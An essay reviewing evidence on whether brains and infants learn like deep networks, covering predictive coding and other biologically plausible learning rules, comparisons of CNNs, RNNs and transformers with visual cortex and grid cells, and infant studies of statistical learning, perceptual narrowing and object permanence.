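Feedback connections in the cortex change the activity of the neurons they reach, whereas backpropagation computes errors without changing the network's activity. It is therefore hard to see how cortical feedback could deliver a pure error signal.

In 2020 Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested that this interference might be how the brain learns. They proposed that feedback pushes neurons towards activity that would have given a better answer, and that the resulting change in a neuron's activity serves as its error. If feedback raises the hidden unit in the example from 1 to 1.05, its error is +0.05, so the connections from its active inputs should strengthen. A synapse could make that change using only the activity of the two neurons it connects, which would also answer the objection that synapses have only local information.

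The neuron still has to separate the feedback from its other input. One proposal relies on the shape of pyramidal neurons, which receive most sensory input near the cell body and much of their feedback on distant dendrites. In the model from *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, each dendrite computes an error by comparing excitation from higher areas with inhibition from neighbouring cells. The model in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* uses separate neurons for errors and learns continuously, without alternating between answering and learning phases. These models show that cortical circuits could separate feedback from other input, but experiments on animals are needed to test whether real circuits do so in these ways.

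### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of the cortex in which each level predicts the activity of the level below, and only the prediction errors travel upwards. Researchers have since turned it into a training method in which the predictions usually run from input to output.

In the two-weight network, the first weight predicts that the hidden activity will be 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the second predicts that the output will be 0.4 times the hidden activity. During training, the output is held at the right answer, 1. The hidden activity h then shifts until it minimises the total squared error:

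E = ½(h − 1)² + ½(1 − 0.4h)²

The minimum is at h ≈ 1.21, where the hidden unit is 0.21 above its prediction and the output is 0.52 above its own. The weights change only after h reaches this value. Each changes by the step size times the activity at the start of its connection times the error at the end. The weights become about 0.54 and 0.46, and when the output is no longer held fixed, the network outputs 0.50 instead of 0.40.

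At the minimum, the hidden error is exactly w₂ times the output error (0.4 × 0.52 ≈ 0.21). Backpropagation shares out the error by the same rule, but this network reached the result by settling, with each unit responding only to its neighbours. This form of predictive coding therefore resolves the objection about local information. It still uses w₂ in both directions, so the objection about matched weights needs a different remedy.

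For years, predictive coding worked only in fairly shallow networks. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, traced this to two problems. As layers are added, a network's initial activity tends to fade away or explode, and the activity becomes very slow to settle. They fixed the first problem by rescaling the layers, and trained networks of up to 128 layers to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, which are simple tasks that need far fewer layers.

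In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) ran a much harder test, at a scale where no predictive coding network had worked before. They let a network settle with its outputs nudged slightly towards the right answer, then again with them nudged slightly away, and changed the weights according to the difference between the two settled states. As the nudges get smaller, the weight changes approach those of gradient descent. The top five guesses of their ten-layer CNN missed the right label for 13.23% of ImageNet images, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained with backpropagation.

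Kerjan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two settled states is hard to reconcile with neuroscience. A version that needs only one settled state, with the direction of the nudge chosen at random for each image, was still competitive.

Rules with no such error signal have done worse. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, an earlier Hebbian method cited in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) included the right label in its top five guesses only 37% of the time. Al Mubasher and Awad find that the largest networks of every type still depend on backpropagation or its close relatives. They attribute this partly to hardware, because AI chips handle backpropagation's large, regular matrix calculations well and scattered local updates poorly. Backpropagation's lead may therefore partly reflect the hardware rather than the quality of the rule.

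### Prospective configuration

Kerjan and colleagues use predictive coding to get as close to gradient descent as they can. Song and colleagues think this wastes predictive coding's main advantage. They prefer a principle they call "prospective configuration", in which neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, and synapses then change to make that activity permanent. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the activity changes as a result.

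In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation weakens the connections between the sight of the river and the expected sound. Some of those connections also lead to the expected smell, so the next day the bear expects less salmon, although that prediction was correct. With prospective configuration, the shared hidden neurons become less active first. This produces an error in the prediction of salmon, and the network strengthens the connections to the smell to compensate.

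In Song and colleagues' simulations, networks trained by prospective configuration learned faster than networks trained by backpropagation when they updated after every example, as animals do, and forgot less when they alternated between two tasks. They also did better with little data and on three simple reinforcement learning problems. The largest image test in that study used CIFAR-10. Kerjan and colleagues found that moving the outputs directly towards the right answer, which is closer to Song and colleagues' method, matched gentle nudging on small photographs in 100 classes but did clearly worse on a reduced version of ImageNet. The advantages of prospective configuration may therefore not carry over to large problems.

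Song and colleagues also compared the two rules with human behaviour. In one experiment, people moved a stick to a target while a force disturbed the movement in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later, a single trial that paired the "blue" force with a red background changed how people moved the next time they saw blue. Backpropagation cannot produce this effect in Song and colleagues' network, because it changes a connection's weight in proportion to the activity of the unit the connection comes from, and the unit for blue is inactive when the background is red. When the network settles before its weights change, the familiar force partly activates the blue unit, so that unit's weights change too.

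The fit is good evidence that people infer which situation they are in before they learn from it. It is weaker evidence about synapses, because other scientists had already explained the same data with statistical models that contain no neurons.

### Learning over time without a stored history

Backpropagation through time would be even harder for a brain, because it would need to keep an exact record of its past activity and work through it in reverse. Ordinary predictive coding avoids this by leaving out the contributions of earlier steps. In the recurrent example above, it would compute only the last step's contribution, −0.75, which is half the slope.

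An older method called real-time recurrent learning gets the full answer without going back through earlier steps. It keeps a running total of the weight's effect on the current state. At each step, the new total is the previous state plus the weight times the old total. After the second step the total is 1, and after the third it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Multiplying this by the final slope of −1.5 gives −1.5, as before.

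Potter and Rhodes (2026), in *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding*, combined this method with predictive coding and nearly matched backpropagation through time. Their network needed 1.865 bits per byte to predict Wikipedia text, compared with 1.864 for backpropagation through time, and scored 20.23 on a standard measure of translation between English and French, compared with 20.29. So learning over long stretches does not require a stored history. However, the running totals can take a lot of memory and computation. In a fully connected recurrent layer of 1,000 units, each of the million weights can affect every unit, so the network has to keep a billion totals up to date. That is a thousand for each weight, and it's hard to imagine a synapse keeping that many.

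### Error signals in living mice

Until recently, nobody could check whether real neurons receive individual error signals, because nobody knew how each neuron should change for an animal to do better. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, got around this by deciding what each neuron should do. They linked eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group of these neurons turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other group turned it away. The mouse got a reward when the pattern reached the target. Six mice learned the task.

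Francioni and colleagues recorded each neuron's cell body and its distant dendrites, and looked for dendritic signals that were stronger or weaker than the cell body's activity would predict. In all six mice, these signals were opposite in the helpful and unhelpful neurons. While the error was shrinking, the dendrites of the helpful neurons were relatively more active and those of the unhelpful neurons relatively less, and while the error was growing the pattern reversed. If the brain sent out one general signal, both groups should have received the same one. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells that suppress the distant dendrites, the signals disappeared and the mice learned less well.

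This is the best evidence so far that the cortex does more than broadcast a single reward signal. It does not show that the cortex uses backpropagation. The dendritic signals followed whether the error was rising or falling, whereas backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues also leave open whether the signals change synapses or only help control activity in the moment. Suppressing the dendrites could have disrupted other things the mice needed for learning. The neurons also controlled the screen directly, so the experiment gives little evidence about how an error might reach neurons many connections away from the behaviour.

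### Hinton's reversal

Hinton helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s and spent decades looking for the brain's equivalent. Quanta Magazine (2021) recounts a talk in which he recalled his daughter replying "Oh, Daddy, not again" when he told his family that he had finally worked out how the brain learns.

By 2023 Hinton had come to suspect that the brain doesn't learn by backpropagation, and that backpropagation may be the better method. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while the largest language models of the time had perhaps a trillion weights, yet the models stored far more facts than any one person knows. This suggested to him that backpropagation packs more knowledge into each connection than the brain's method does.

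The models had also read far more than anyone could in a lifetime, so their store of facts is not by itself evidence of a better learning rule. Weights and synapses may not be comparable units either. But the two systems face different problems. A long human life lasts about two billion seconds, so a person has some 50,000 synapses for every second of experience, while a language model has far fewer connections and much more data. Backpropagation could therefore be better at compressing a vast amount of text, and the brain's rule better at learning from a few examples, as Song and colleagues believe. If Hinton is right, networks may reach general intelligence partly because they do not learn as infants do. That would support the weak conclusion that deep learning could yield AGI, but count against the analogy with infants.

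### The same rule or the same job

The analogy does not require the brain to use backpropagation. Any small change to the weights that reduces the error must point at least partly in the direction of gradient descent. The feedback alignment step in the two-weight example is only about 16 degrees away from that direction. Predictive coding reaches nearly the same accuracy as backpropagation on ImageNet by a quite different process. If the second premise claims only a resemblance "at a high level", brains need only have some rule that reduces error across many layers.

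That is still a substantial claim, and neuroscientists have not established it. Hebb's rule alone would not be enough to make it true, and learning from a single dopamine signal would probably be too slow in a network the size of the cortex. The brain would also need a source for the error, since nobody gives an infant the correct activity for its output neurons. Prediction is a plausible source, because the next sight or sound shows what the infant should have expected, as when the bear expects to hear water and doesn't.

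The strong conclusion, that a child's experience would be enough, also requires the artificial learning rule to be about as efficient as the brain's, whether or not it works in the same way. Two rules can reduce the same error and still differ in how many examples they need and how much old knowledge they overwrite. If a network needed a thousand childhoods of experience to learn what an infant learns in one, it could not match the infant's result from the same experience, even if it were reducing the same error.

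## Convolutional and recurrent networks compared with brain circuits

The CNN is more plausibly brain-like than most network designs because it was based on research on the visual cortex. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, fired when an edge at a particular angle appeared at a particular spot in the cat's view. Others, which they called complex cells, also responded to edges at a particular angle, but kept responding if the edge moved a little. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell gets its input from several simple cells that respond to the same angle at slightly different places. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) recounts that later models of vision repeated this arrangement in each higher visual area.

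For example, a row of six pixels with the brightness values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has an edge in the middle. Five "simple" units each subtract one pixel's brightness from its right-hand neighbour's, and their outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. A "complex" unit then takes the largest of the five outputs, which is 1. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the simple units' outputs become 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, but the complex unit's output is still 1.

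In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this plan, the Neocognitron. Layers that detected features alternated with layers that pooled them over nearby positions, and every detector for a given feature had the same weights. Fukushima was trying to build a working vision system from what was known, which Zador told Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, was an exception at the time. Most physiologists who followed Hubel and Wiesel described what the neurons in each area respond to, and Zador thinks they took a while to notice how hard vision is. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network with a similar layout to read handwritten digits. AlexNet, the CNN that won ImageNet in 2012, is a much larger descendant of these networks.

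### What the CNN keeps and what it leaves out

In monkeys and people, visual signals pass through areas V1, V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to particular kinds of object. Each V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. Neurons in higher areas have larger receptive fields, and their responses change less when an object's size or angle changes. CNNs also have local receptive fields and a hierarchy.

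Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) differ from the cortex in using the same weights at every position in an image. When training improves a CNN's edge detector, the improvement applies across the whole image. The cortex has separate synapses for each part of the visual field, and no known mechanism copies a change from one of them to all the others. Copying may be unnecessary, because edges of every angle turn up everywhere and each patch of cortex could learn much the same detectors from its own input. But the cortex would then have to learn or inherit the uniformity that is built into a CNN.

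An ordinary CNN also has little or no feedback from later layers to earlier ones when it is in use, whereas the higher areas of the cortex send many connections back to the lower ones. Slagter (2023) objects that such networks treat perception as largely bottom-up, when human perception is active and guided from the top down.

RNNs, like the cortex, have loops. Neurons within a cortical area excite and inhibit one another, and connected areas usually send signals in both directions, so the cortex's activity depends on its own recent past, as an RNN's does. But a standard RNN connects every unit in a layer to every other, whereas cortical neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. It also updates all its units at the same moment, while signals in the cortex arrive after varying delays. Finally, one RNN unit can have positive weights to some units and negative weights to others, but nearly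 all cortical neurons are either excitatory or inhibitory.

It is unclear how much the missing loops matter for vision. A network without loops can imitate an RNN for a fixed number of time steps, because each step is equivalent to a layer with the same weights. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, say that recurrence and feedback play key roles in primate vision, but that networks with these features are hard to scale up. They think an ordinary network might learn the same strategies from the right data.

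### How to compare a network with a brain

No unit in a network corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers compare the two indirectly. One method is regression. Researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a network, and use some of the pictures to find the weighted sum of the network's units that best reproduces a neuron's firing. They then test that sum on the remaining pictures. The score is the share of the neuron's variation from picture to picture that the sum predicts, usually after allowing for random variation between repeated showings of the same picture.

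The other method, representational similarity analysis, compares pairs of pictures. Suppose that a brain's activity patterns differ by 0.2 for a cat and a dog, 0.8 for a dog and a car, and 0.9 for a cat and a car. A network with differences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 puts the pairs in the same order, so its rank correlation with the brain is 1. A network with differences of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 puts them in the opposite order and scores −1. This method doesn't require matching units to neurons, and it works with brain scans as well as electrode recordings.

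### Networks and monkeys

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) used regression to make the best-known case for the resemblance in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at 5,760 images, each for a tenth of a second. The images showed objects from eight categories, such as faces, chairs and boats, at various sizes and angles against unrelated backgrounds.

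Yamins and colleagues then tested nearly 6,000 small CNNs on the same images. The better a network sorted the objects into categories, the better it predicted activity in IT. The correlation was 0.55 among randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among designs that a search procedure had picked for their sorting ability, without using any data from the monkeys.

They then built a stronger, four-layer network, which was about as accurate as a classifier that used the recordings from IT. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation at a typical IT site, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below best matched V4, which provides most of IT's input, and predicted 51.7% of the explainable variation there. A hypothetical model based only on each object's category predicted IT much less well, so the network's match with IT was not just a result of both distinguishing the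 same categories.

This is good evidence about what the visual cortex represents but poor evidence about how it learns. The thousands of small networks had random weights, drawn from ranges that the search could adjust. The search varied 57 settings, including the number of layers and the thresholds of the units, so it was more like evolution than like a child's learning. Yamins and colleagues also counted only the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after an image appeared, when feedback has had little time to act.

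### Networks and two-month-old infants

Rhodri Cusack's group at Trinity College Dublin has compared neural networks with infants' brains. An early report, *Deep Neural Network Models of Infant Visual Cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2024), describes scanning 130 two-month-olds, 65 of them again at nine months, and 17 adults. The group used functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The infants were awake, according to Trinity College Dublin's *I see a rubber duck* (2026). They saw 36 pictures, three from each of 12 categories such as cats, trees and shopping carts. The full study, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in February 2026, had usable scans from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds.

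In two-month-old infants, activity in the ventral visual cortex, which includes the human counterpart of IT, was already more similar for pictures from the same category than for pictures from different categories. In the early report, this remained true after O'Doherty and colleagues controlled for similarities in size, colour and shape.

O'Doherty and colleagues compared the scans with three versions of AlexNet: one with random weights, one trained on labelled photographs, and one trained by self-supervision. The trained networks fitted the scans better than the untrained one at every age. The researchers had expected a network early in its training to fit the infants best, because infants have seen tens of thousands of times fewer images than a fully trained network. The untrained network fitted infants better than it fitted adults, and the match with the trained networks grew stronger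 as the children got older.

This does not show that the infants had learned their categories. O'Grady (2026) points out in *Trinity Neuroscientist Show That Babies Might Be Smarter Than They Seem* that they might have learned them within weeks or been born with much of the structure. AlexNet needed more than a million photographs, while the infants had lived for about two months and slept through much of that time. Cusack concludes that babies learn much more quickly than today's AI models, but part of the difference could come from structure the infants were born with.

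The infants' brains also did not mature in the order of a CNN's layers. A region on the side of the brain that supports shape perception showed no categories at two months, although the ventral cortex did. Cusack suggested in The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* that this region might develop later because it depends on reaching and grasping. O'Doherty suggested that individual infants might have categories there, but in patterns that vary too much between infants to show up in the group results.

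The group's next comparison suggests that training data affect the match. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Models trained on infant views are more predictive of infant visual cortex*, compared two transformers of the same design. One was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, and the other on 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances recorded by a camera on one child's head. The network trained on the child's recordings better matched the two-month-olds' ventral cortex, while the web-trained network better matched the adults'. But the web-trained network had over 600 times as many images, so the child's viewpoint may not be the only reason for the difference.

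### What a good prediction can hide

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues think researchers read far too much into such scores. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) notes that a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, even though the two have entirely different mechanisms.

In one experiment, researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs so that the location of each patch indicated the object's category, and networks learned to use the patch instead of the object. When the distances between patches mirrored the differences between categories in macaque inferior temporal cortex, these networks scored about as well on representational similarity as networks trained on natural photographs. The experiment shows that a high score is possible without normal object recognition, but because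 the researchers arranged the patches to fit the macaque data, it does not show that ordinary networks get their scores this way.

Other experiments show that ordinary networks often rely on different features than people do. If a picture combines the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people call it a cat, while many networks classify it by its texture. Shape and texture usually go together in natural photographs, so a network that responds to texture can still predict a neuron that responds to shape. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) reports that when researchers swapped the vertical positions of an object's parts, people changed their classification and the network did not.

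The evidence for the match was also weak. Brain-Score is a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. In 2022 its IT scores came from five studies of only three monkeys. One network ranked in the top 10 on one set of V1 recordings and outside the top 110 on another. Even untrained networks often made fairly good predictions.

Bowers and colleagues would rather judge models by whether they reproduce the results of controlled psychological experiments. They favour older theories, such as one in which people recognise objects from the arrangement of simple three-dimensional parts. But some models based on these theories cannot take a photograph as input, so nobody can test them on the recordings that CNNs predict. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend deep networks as a general framework that researchers can extend to individual psychological findings. Linsley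 and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, propose changing the data and learning algorithms.

### Better vision, worse models of the brain

Linsley, Rodriguez, Serre and colleagues (2023) found that the trend reported by Yamins and colleagues no longer held. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, they tested 135 networks on recordings from IT in two macaques. As ImageNet accuracy rose, even the best predictors at each level of accuracy became worse at predicting the neurons' responses. A network with 84.9% accuracy predicted them no better than one with 74.3%. Transformers and self-supervised networks showed the same trade-off. The recordings covered only 95 neurons and 14 images per monkey, but the same pattern appeared in three separate Brain-Score datasets.

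Linsley and colleagues (2025) put the turning point on Brain-Score at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks predicted around half of the variation in IT. The network at that point was a recurrent CNN, which mildly supports the value of loops. A 2023 network was more accurate than people but matched IT only as well as one from 2019.

They think the newer networks recognise objects in ways that people don't. To test this, they had people highlight the parts of each picture that were most useful for recognising the object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's answer. The match was worse for the most accurate networks, which relied more on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks.

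Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues could partly repair the match by changing the training. They added a penalty for the difference between the two maps, so the total error became roughly:

total error = classification error + λ × (difference between the network's map and people's map)

Here λ is the weight given to the maps. The six networks that Linsley and colleagues trained this way predicted IT better than any of the others. Because all six had ordinary architectures, they concluded that data and training methods matter far more than architecture for predicting IT.

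That is a good reply to the view that deep networks are the wrong kind of model, but it gives less support to the analogy with infants. The improvement depended on human maps for 200,000 images, and infants get nothing like that. Linsley, Feng and Serre hope that training in moving, realistic environments could replace the maps, though they say earlier, smaller-scale attempts had mixed results.

### Grid cells in recurrent networks

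The best-known match between RNNs and the brain involves grid cells. Each of these neurons, in a region next to the hippocampus, fires whenever an animal passes any point of a triangular lattice across the floor. They may help with path integration, which is tracking one's position from one's speed and direction. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues trained RNNs on path integration, allowed no negative activity, and found units with hexagonal patterns like those of grid cells. Training on the task seemed to lead the networks to the brain's solution, and they fitted neural recordings better than hand-designed models did.

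Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this with more than 11,000 networks. Most learned to track a position in a 2.2-metre-square arena to within 10 centimetres, but few contained even one grid-like unit. Whether grids appeared depended on the form of output the network was trained to produce. They did not appear in networks trained to output coordinates, or in networks whose output units each had a simple peak of activity at one location. They appeared when each output also had a ring of inhibition around its peak, which the brain's location-specific cells do not have.

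The grids also lacked some features of real ones. A mammal's grid cells come in several groups, each with a spacing about 1.4 times that of the next smaller group. The networks usually produced a single spacing, which depended on the width the programmer chose for the output peaks.

Sorscher and colleagues' theory predicts grids only in networks with certain settings, so the absence of grids from many networks does not by itself refute it. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also tested networks with those settings, and most scored no better than filtered random noise. The dispute continues, and *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* still treats grid-like activity in such networks as well established. But these experiments show that a network can do the same task as a brain region without developing the same representation.

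### Transformers

Zador told Middlebrooks that transformers bear "very little resemblance to anything that I expect to find in the brain". He attributes their success mainly to how well they suit current AI chips. ChatGPT, which uses a transformer, evidently still did better than he expected. He admitted that until he tried it, he had insisted that a language model without any grounding in the physical world would never be much good.

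Transformers do not fit brain recordings noticeably worse than CNNs do, at least in vision. Among the most accurate networks that Linsley, Feng and Serre analysed, architecture type made no detectable difference to how well they matched IT. The network that best matched two-month-olds in Cusack's 2025 comparison was a transformer. Similar representations are therefore only weak evidence that a network and the brain have similar circuits.

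### From similar representations to similar learning

The resemblance between networks and brains is even weaker evidence that they learn in similar ways. Supervised and self-supervised versions of AlexNet both resemble the infant visual cortex, although they learned from different signals. Yamins and colleagues searched through network designs and found IT-like activity in some with random weights, and some of what the Dublin group saw in two-month-old infants may come from evolution rather than learning. All of these processes can produce a system that separates animals from objects, partly because animals and objects look different.

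The matches do support the more modest claim that recognising objects pushes quite different systems towards some of the same representations. That is encouraging for deep learning, but it also suggests that a network may not need an infant's training to acquire some of an infant's representations. To support the second premise, researchers would have to compare how networks and infants learn as well as what they learn. If a network and an infant with similar experience acquired the same abilities in the same order, and made the same mistakes along the way, it would be much harder to explain the resemblance by the task alone.

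## Do networks in training pass through the stages infants pass through?

Infants gain some abilities and lose others in a fairly regular order, so psychologists can compare that order with a network's progress during training. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on what infants pick up by watching and listening, without rewards or instruction.

### Finding words in a stream of syllables

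Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so infants have to find the boundaries some other way. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played 8-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech. It consisted of four nonsense words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order with no pauses or stress. The only clue to the boundaries was the transitional probability from one syllable to the next:

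P(Y | X) = frequency of XY / frequency of X

Each word occurred about 45 times. In the word "bidaku", "da" always followed "bi", a probability of 1. Any of the other three words could follow "bidaku", so "pa" followed "ku" only about 15 times out of 45, a probability of 0.33.

Another group of 24 infants heard a similar stream and then test items, some of which were words from the stream and others "part-words" that joined the end of one word to the start of the next. Each item played for as long as the infant looked at a blinking light. The infants listened to part-words for 7.60 seconds on average and to words for 6.77 seconds, a small but reliable difference. The part-words had been rarer in the stream, so the infants might only have noticed how often each item occurred. A follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, used items that had occurred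 equally often and showed that infants use transitional probabilities.

Some theorists had argued that infants' memory and attention were too limited for the kind of statistical learning that neural networks do. In a commentary on the 1996 experiment, Bates and Elman called that conclusion premature. Elman had already built a small RNN with a similar ability in 1990. It received sentences one letter at a time, without spaces, and learned to predict the next letter. Its error was high on the first letter of a word and fell as the word went on, so peaks in the error marked most word boundaries.

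In *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning*, Orhan, Boubenec and King (2025) repeated Saffran's experiment on a much larger network that learns to fill in hidden snippets of sound. They trained it on 900 hours of speech, music and everyday noises, and tested it at 371 points during training, keeping its weights fixed during the tests. After a few repetitions of the nonsense words, the trained network's error dropped on their second and third syllables but stayed high on the first, which was unpredictable. This ability grew almost steadily over training. The network also detected repeating sequences of 5 tones earlier in training than sequences of 20.

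The comparison suggests that what an infant learns in two minutes in the laboratory may depend on months of slower learning beforehand. But networks trained on speech alone did not learn to detect such structures, and networks trained on music learned to do so faster than those trained on everyday noises. Infants hear all three, so these results do not contradict the analogy. They are still surprising, because psychologists first studied this ability as a step towards language.

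Aslin and Saffran (2025) point out in *Statistical learning* that speech outside the laboratory contains an unlimited number of statistics an infant could track. They think inborn biases and earlier learning help infants find the useful ones. For example, an infant who already knows some words can start to track sequences of words instead of syllables.

### Losing foreign sounds

Young infants can hear differences between speech sounds that the adults around them cannot hear. Werker and Tees (1984), in *Cross-language speech perception*, tested infants from English-speaking homes on two pairs of foreign consonants, one from Hindi and the other from Thompson, an indigenous language of British Columbia. A loudspeaker repeated syllables, and when the consonant changed, an infant who turned towards the loudspeaker saw a toy animal light up and move. To pass, the infant had to respond correctly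 to eight out of ten changes.

| Age | Passed on the Hindi pair | Passed on the Thompson pair |
|---|---|---|
| 6–8 months | 11 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| 8–10 months | 8 of 12 | 8 of 14 |
| 10–12 months | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

An infant's failure counted only if the infant could tell "ba" from "da" both before and after, so boredom does not explain the decline. A general problem with difficult sounds does not explain it either, since three infants aged 11 to 12 months from Hindi- or Thompson-speaking homes all passed on their own language's pair. Werker and Tees also followed six infants, who all passed on both pairs at 6 to 8 months and all failed on both at 10 to 12 months.

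Psychologists call this change perceptual narrowing. *Phonetic perceptual reorganization across the first year of life* (2024) reviews replications of the finding, along with similar changes in how infants hear other properties of language. Dupoux and colleagues cite evidence that narrowing also happens in vision: infants can tell individual monkeys' faces apart at 6 months but no longer at 9 months, when they have specialised in human faces. A learner that adapts to the statistics of its surroundings could well show this pattern.

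### Looking longer at impossible events

The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for hidden objects, and concluded that they do not know the objects still exist. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman suspected that the infants knew but could not yet coordinate the movements needed to search, so *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985) measured looking instead.

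Twenty-one infants first watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen swung through all 180 degrees, apparently passing through the box. The experimenters created this effect by using a one-way mirror to switch the infant's view to an identical screen with no box behind it. The infants looked longer at the impossible event. If they had only wanted to see something new, they should have looked longer at the possible one, because they had already seen the full swing many times. Another 22 infants showed no overall preference when the box stood out of the screen's way.

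Psychologists still disagree about what longer looking means. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) repeated the experiment with other combinations of screen and box, and concluded that infants were responding to what was new or familiar. Pupils may widen with surprise, so in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of 21 infants aged 9 to 10 months. They found no clear effect across four kinds of violation. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* points out that even if infants do detect the impossible event, they might also look longer because they want to explore and explain it.

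AI researchers have borrowed the method and use a network's prediction error as its "surprise". *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) tests V-JEPA, a network that learns to predict a compressed description of the hidden parts of a video instead of every pixel. Although V-JEPA wasn't trained on the test, its errors can distinguish possible from impossible events of some types. But *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) warns that averaging the error over the whole video can hide whether it comes from the impossible event or from something else in the scene, which is much the same problem psychologists have with infants.

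### Infancy as pretraining

A horse can walk on the day it is born, while a human takes about a year. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) disputes the usual explanation, which is that humans have large heads and narrow pelvises, so birth has to happen while the brain is still immature. The paper cites a comparison of 271 events in brain development across 18 mammal species, in which human birth comes relatively late in the sequence. Brain scans also show that many of a newborn's connections and patterns of activity already resemble an adult's.

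Cusack and colleagues suggest that infants are doing something like pretraining, which turns a large network into a "foundation model" that developers can adapt to many tasks. Young infants know too few words to learn much from labels, and can do too little to learn much by trial and error, but their senses give them plenty to predict. In this theory, what infants learn at first is not yet connected to their actions, so their behaviour reveals little of it, but it helps them later, when they learn to walk and talk. Engineers have found that simulated agents also adapt to new movements more easily if they first learn by watching without acting.

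The theory predicts that brain systems for naming things and choosing actions become involved only after the helpless period, and that infants learn about the non-social world at least as fast as about people. Cusack and colleagues acknowledge one difficulty, which is that macaques develop similar visual representations despite a much shorter helpless period. The scans of two-month-olds in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* don't settle the matter, because the Dublin group did not test networks partway through training.

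In *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents*, Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025) agree that infants learn a great deal from statistics but deny that they do so before they learn through action. Even fetuses learn how their movements relate to what they feel. Between two and five months, infants start making sounds to get a response from adults. Infants who walk early also tend to talk earlier, though they should be at a disadvantage later if a long passive phase were so valuable. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* proposes that the long dependency leads infants to learn about their caregivers before they can explore for themselves.

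These objections greatly weaken the case for a strict sequence of watching first and acting later. They are weaker objections to the idea that infants learn much of what they know by prediction, and passive learning sometimes works as well as active learning. In an experiment reported in *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning* (Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues, 2025), infants who chose what to hear about learned new words no better than infants who did not choose.

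### Elman's words and the past-tense debate

In another 1990 experiment, Elman trained an RNN to predict the next word in 10,000 short sentences. Each word had an arbitrary code, so the codes for "cat" and "dog" were no more alike than those for "cat" and "break". After training, the network's hidden activity separated nouns from verbs, and living things from objects, because words of the same kind tend to appear in the same places in a sentence.

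Infants can also apply a pattern to sounds they have never heard. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues showed that 7-month-olds who had listened to sequences like "ga ti ga" could tell "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe". Marcus argued that networks like Elman's could not do this. In reply, the psychologist Gerry Altmann pretrained such a network on 10,000 sentences from Elman's grammar before giving it Marcus's syllables. It then predicted sequences with the familiar pattern better than sequences without it. But as *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* points out, the network went through the test items several times, so its test differed from the infants'.

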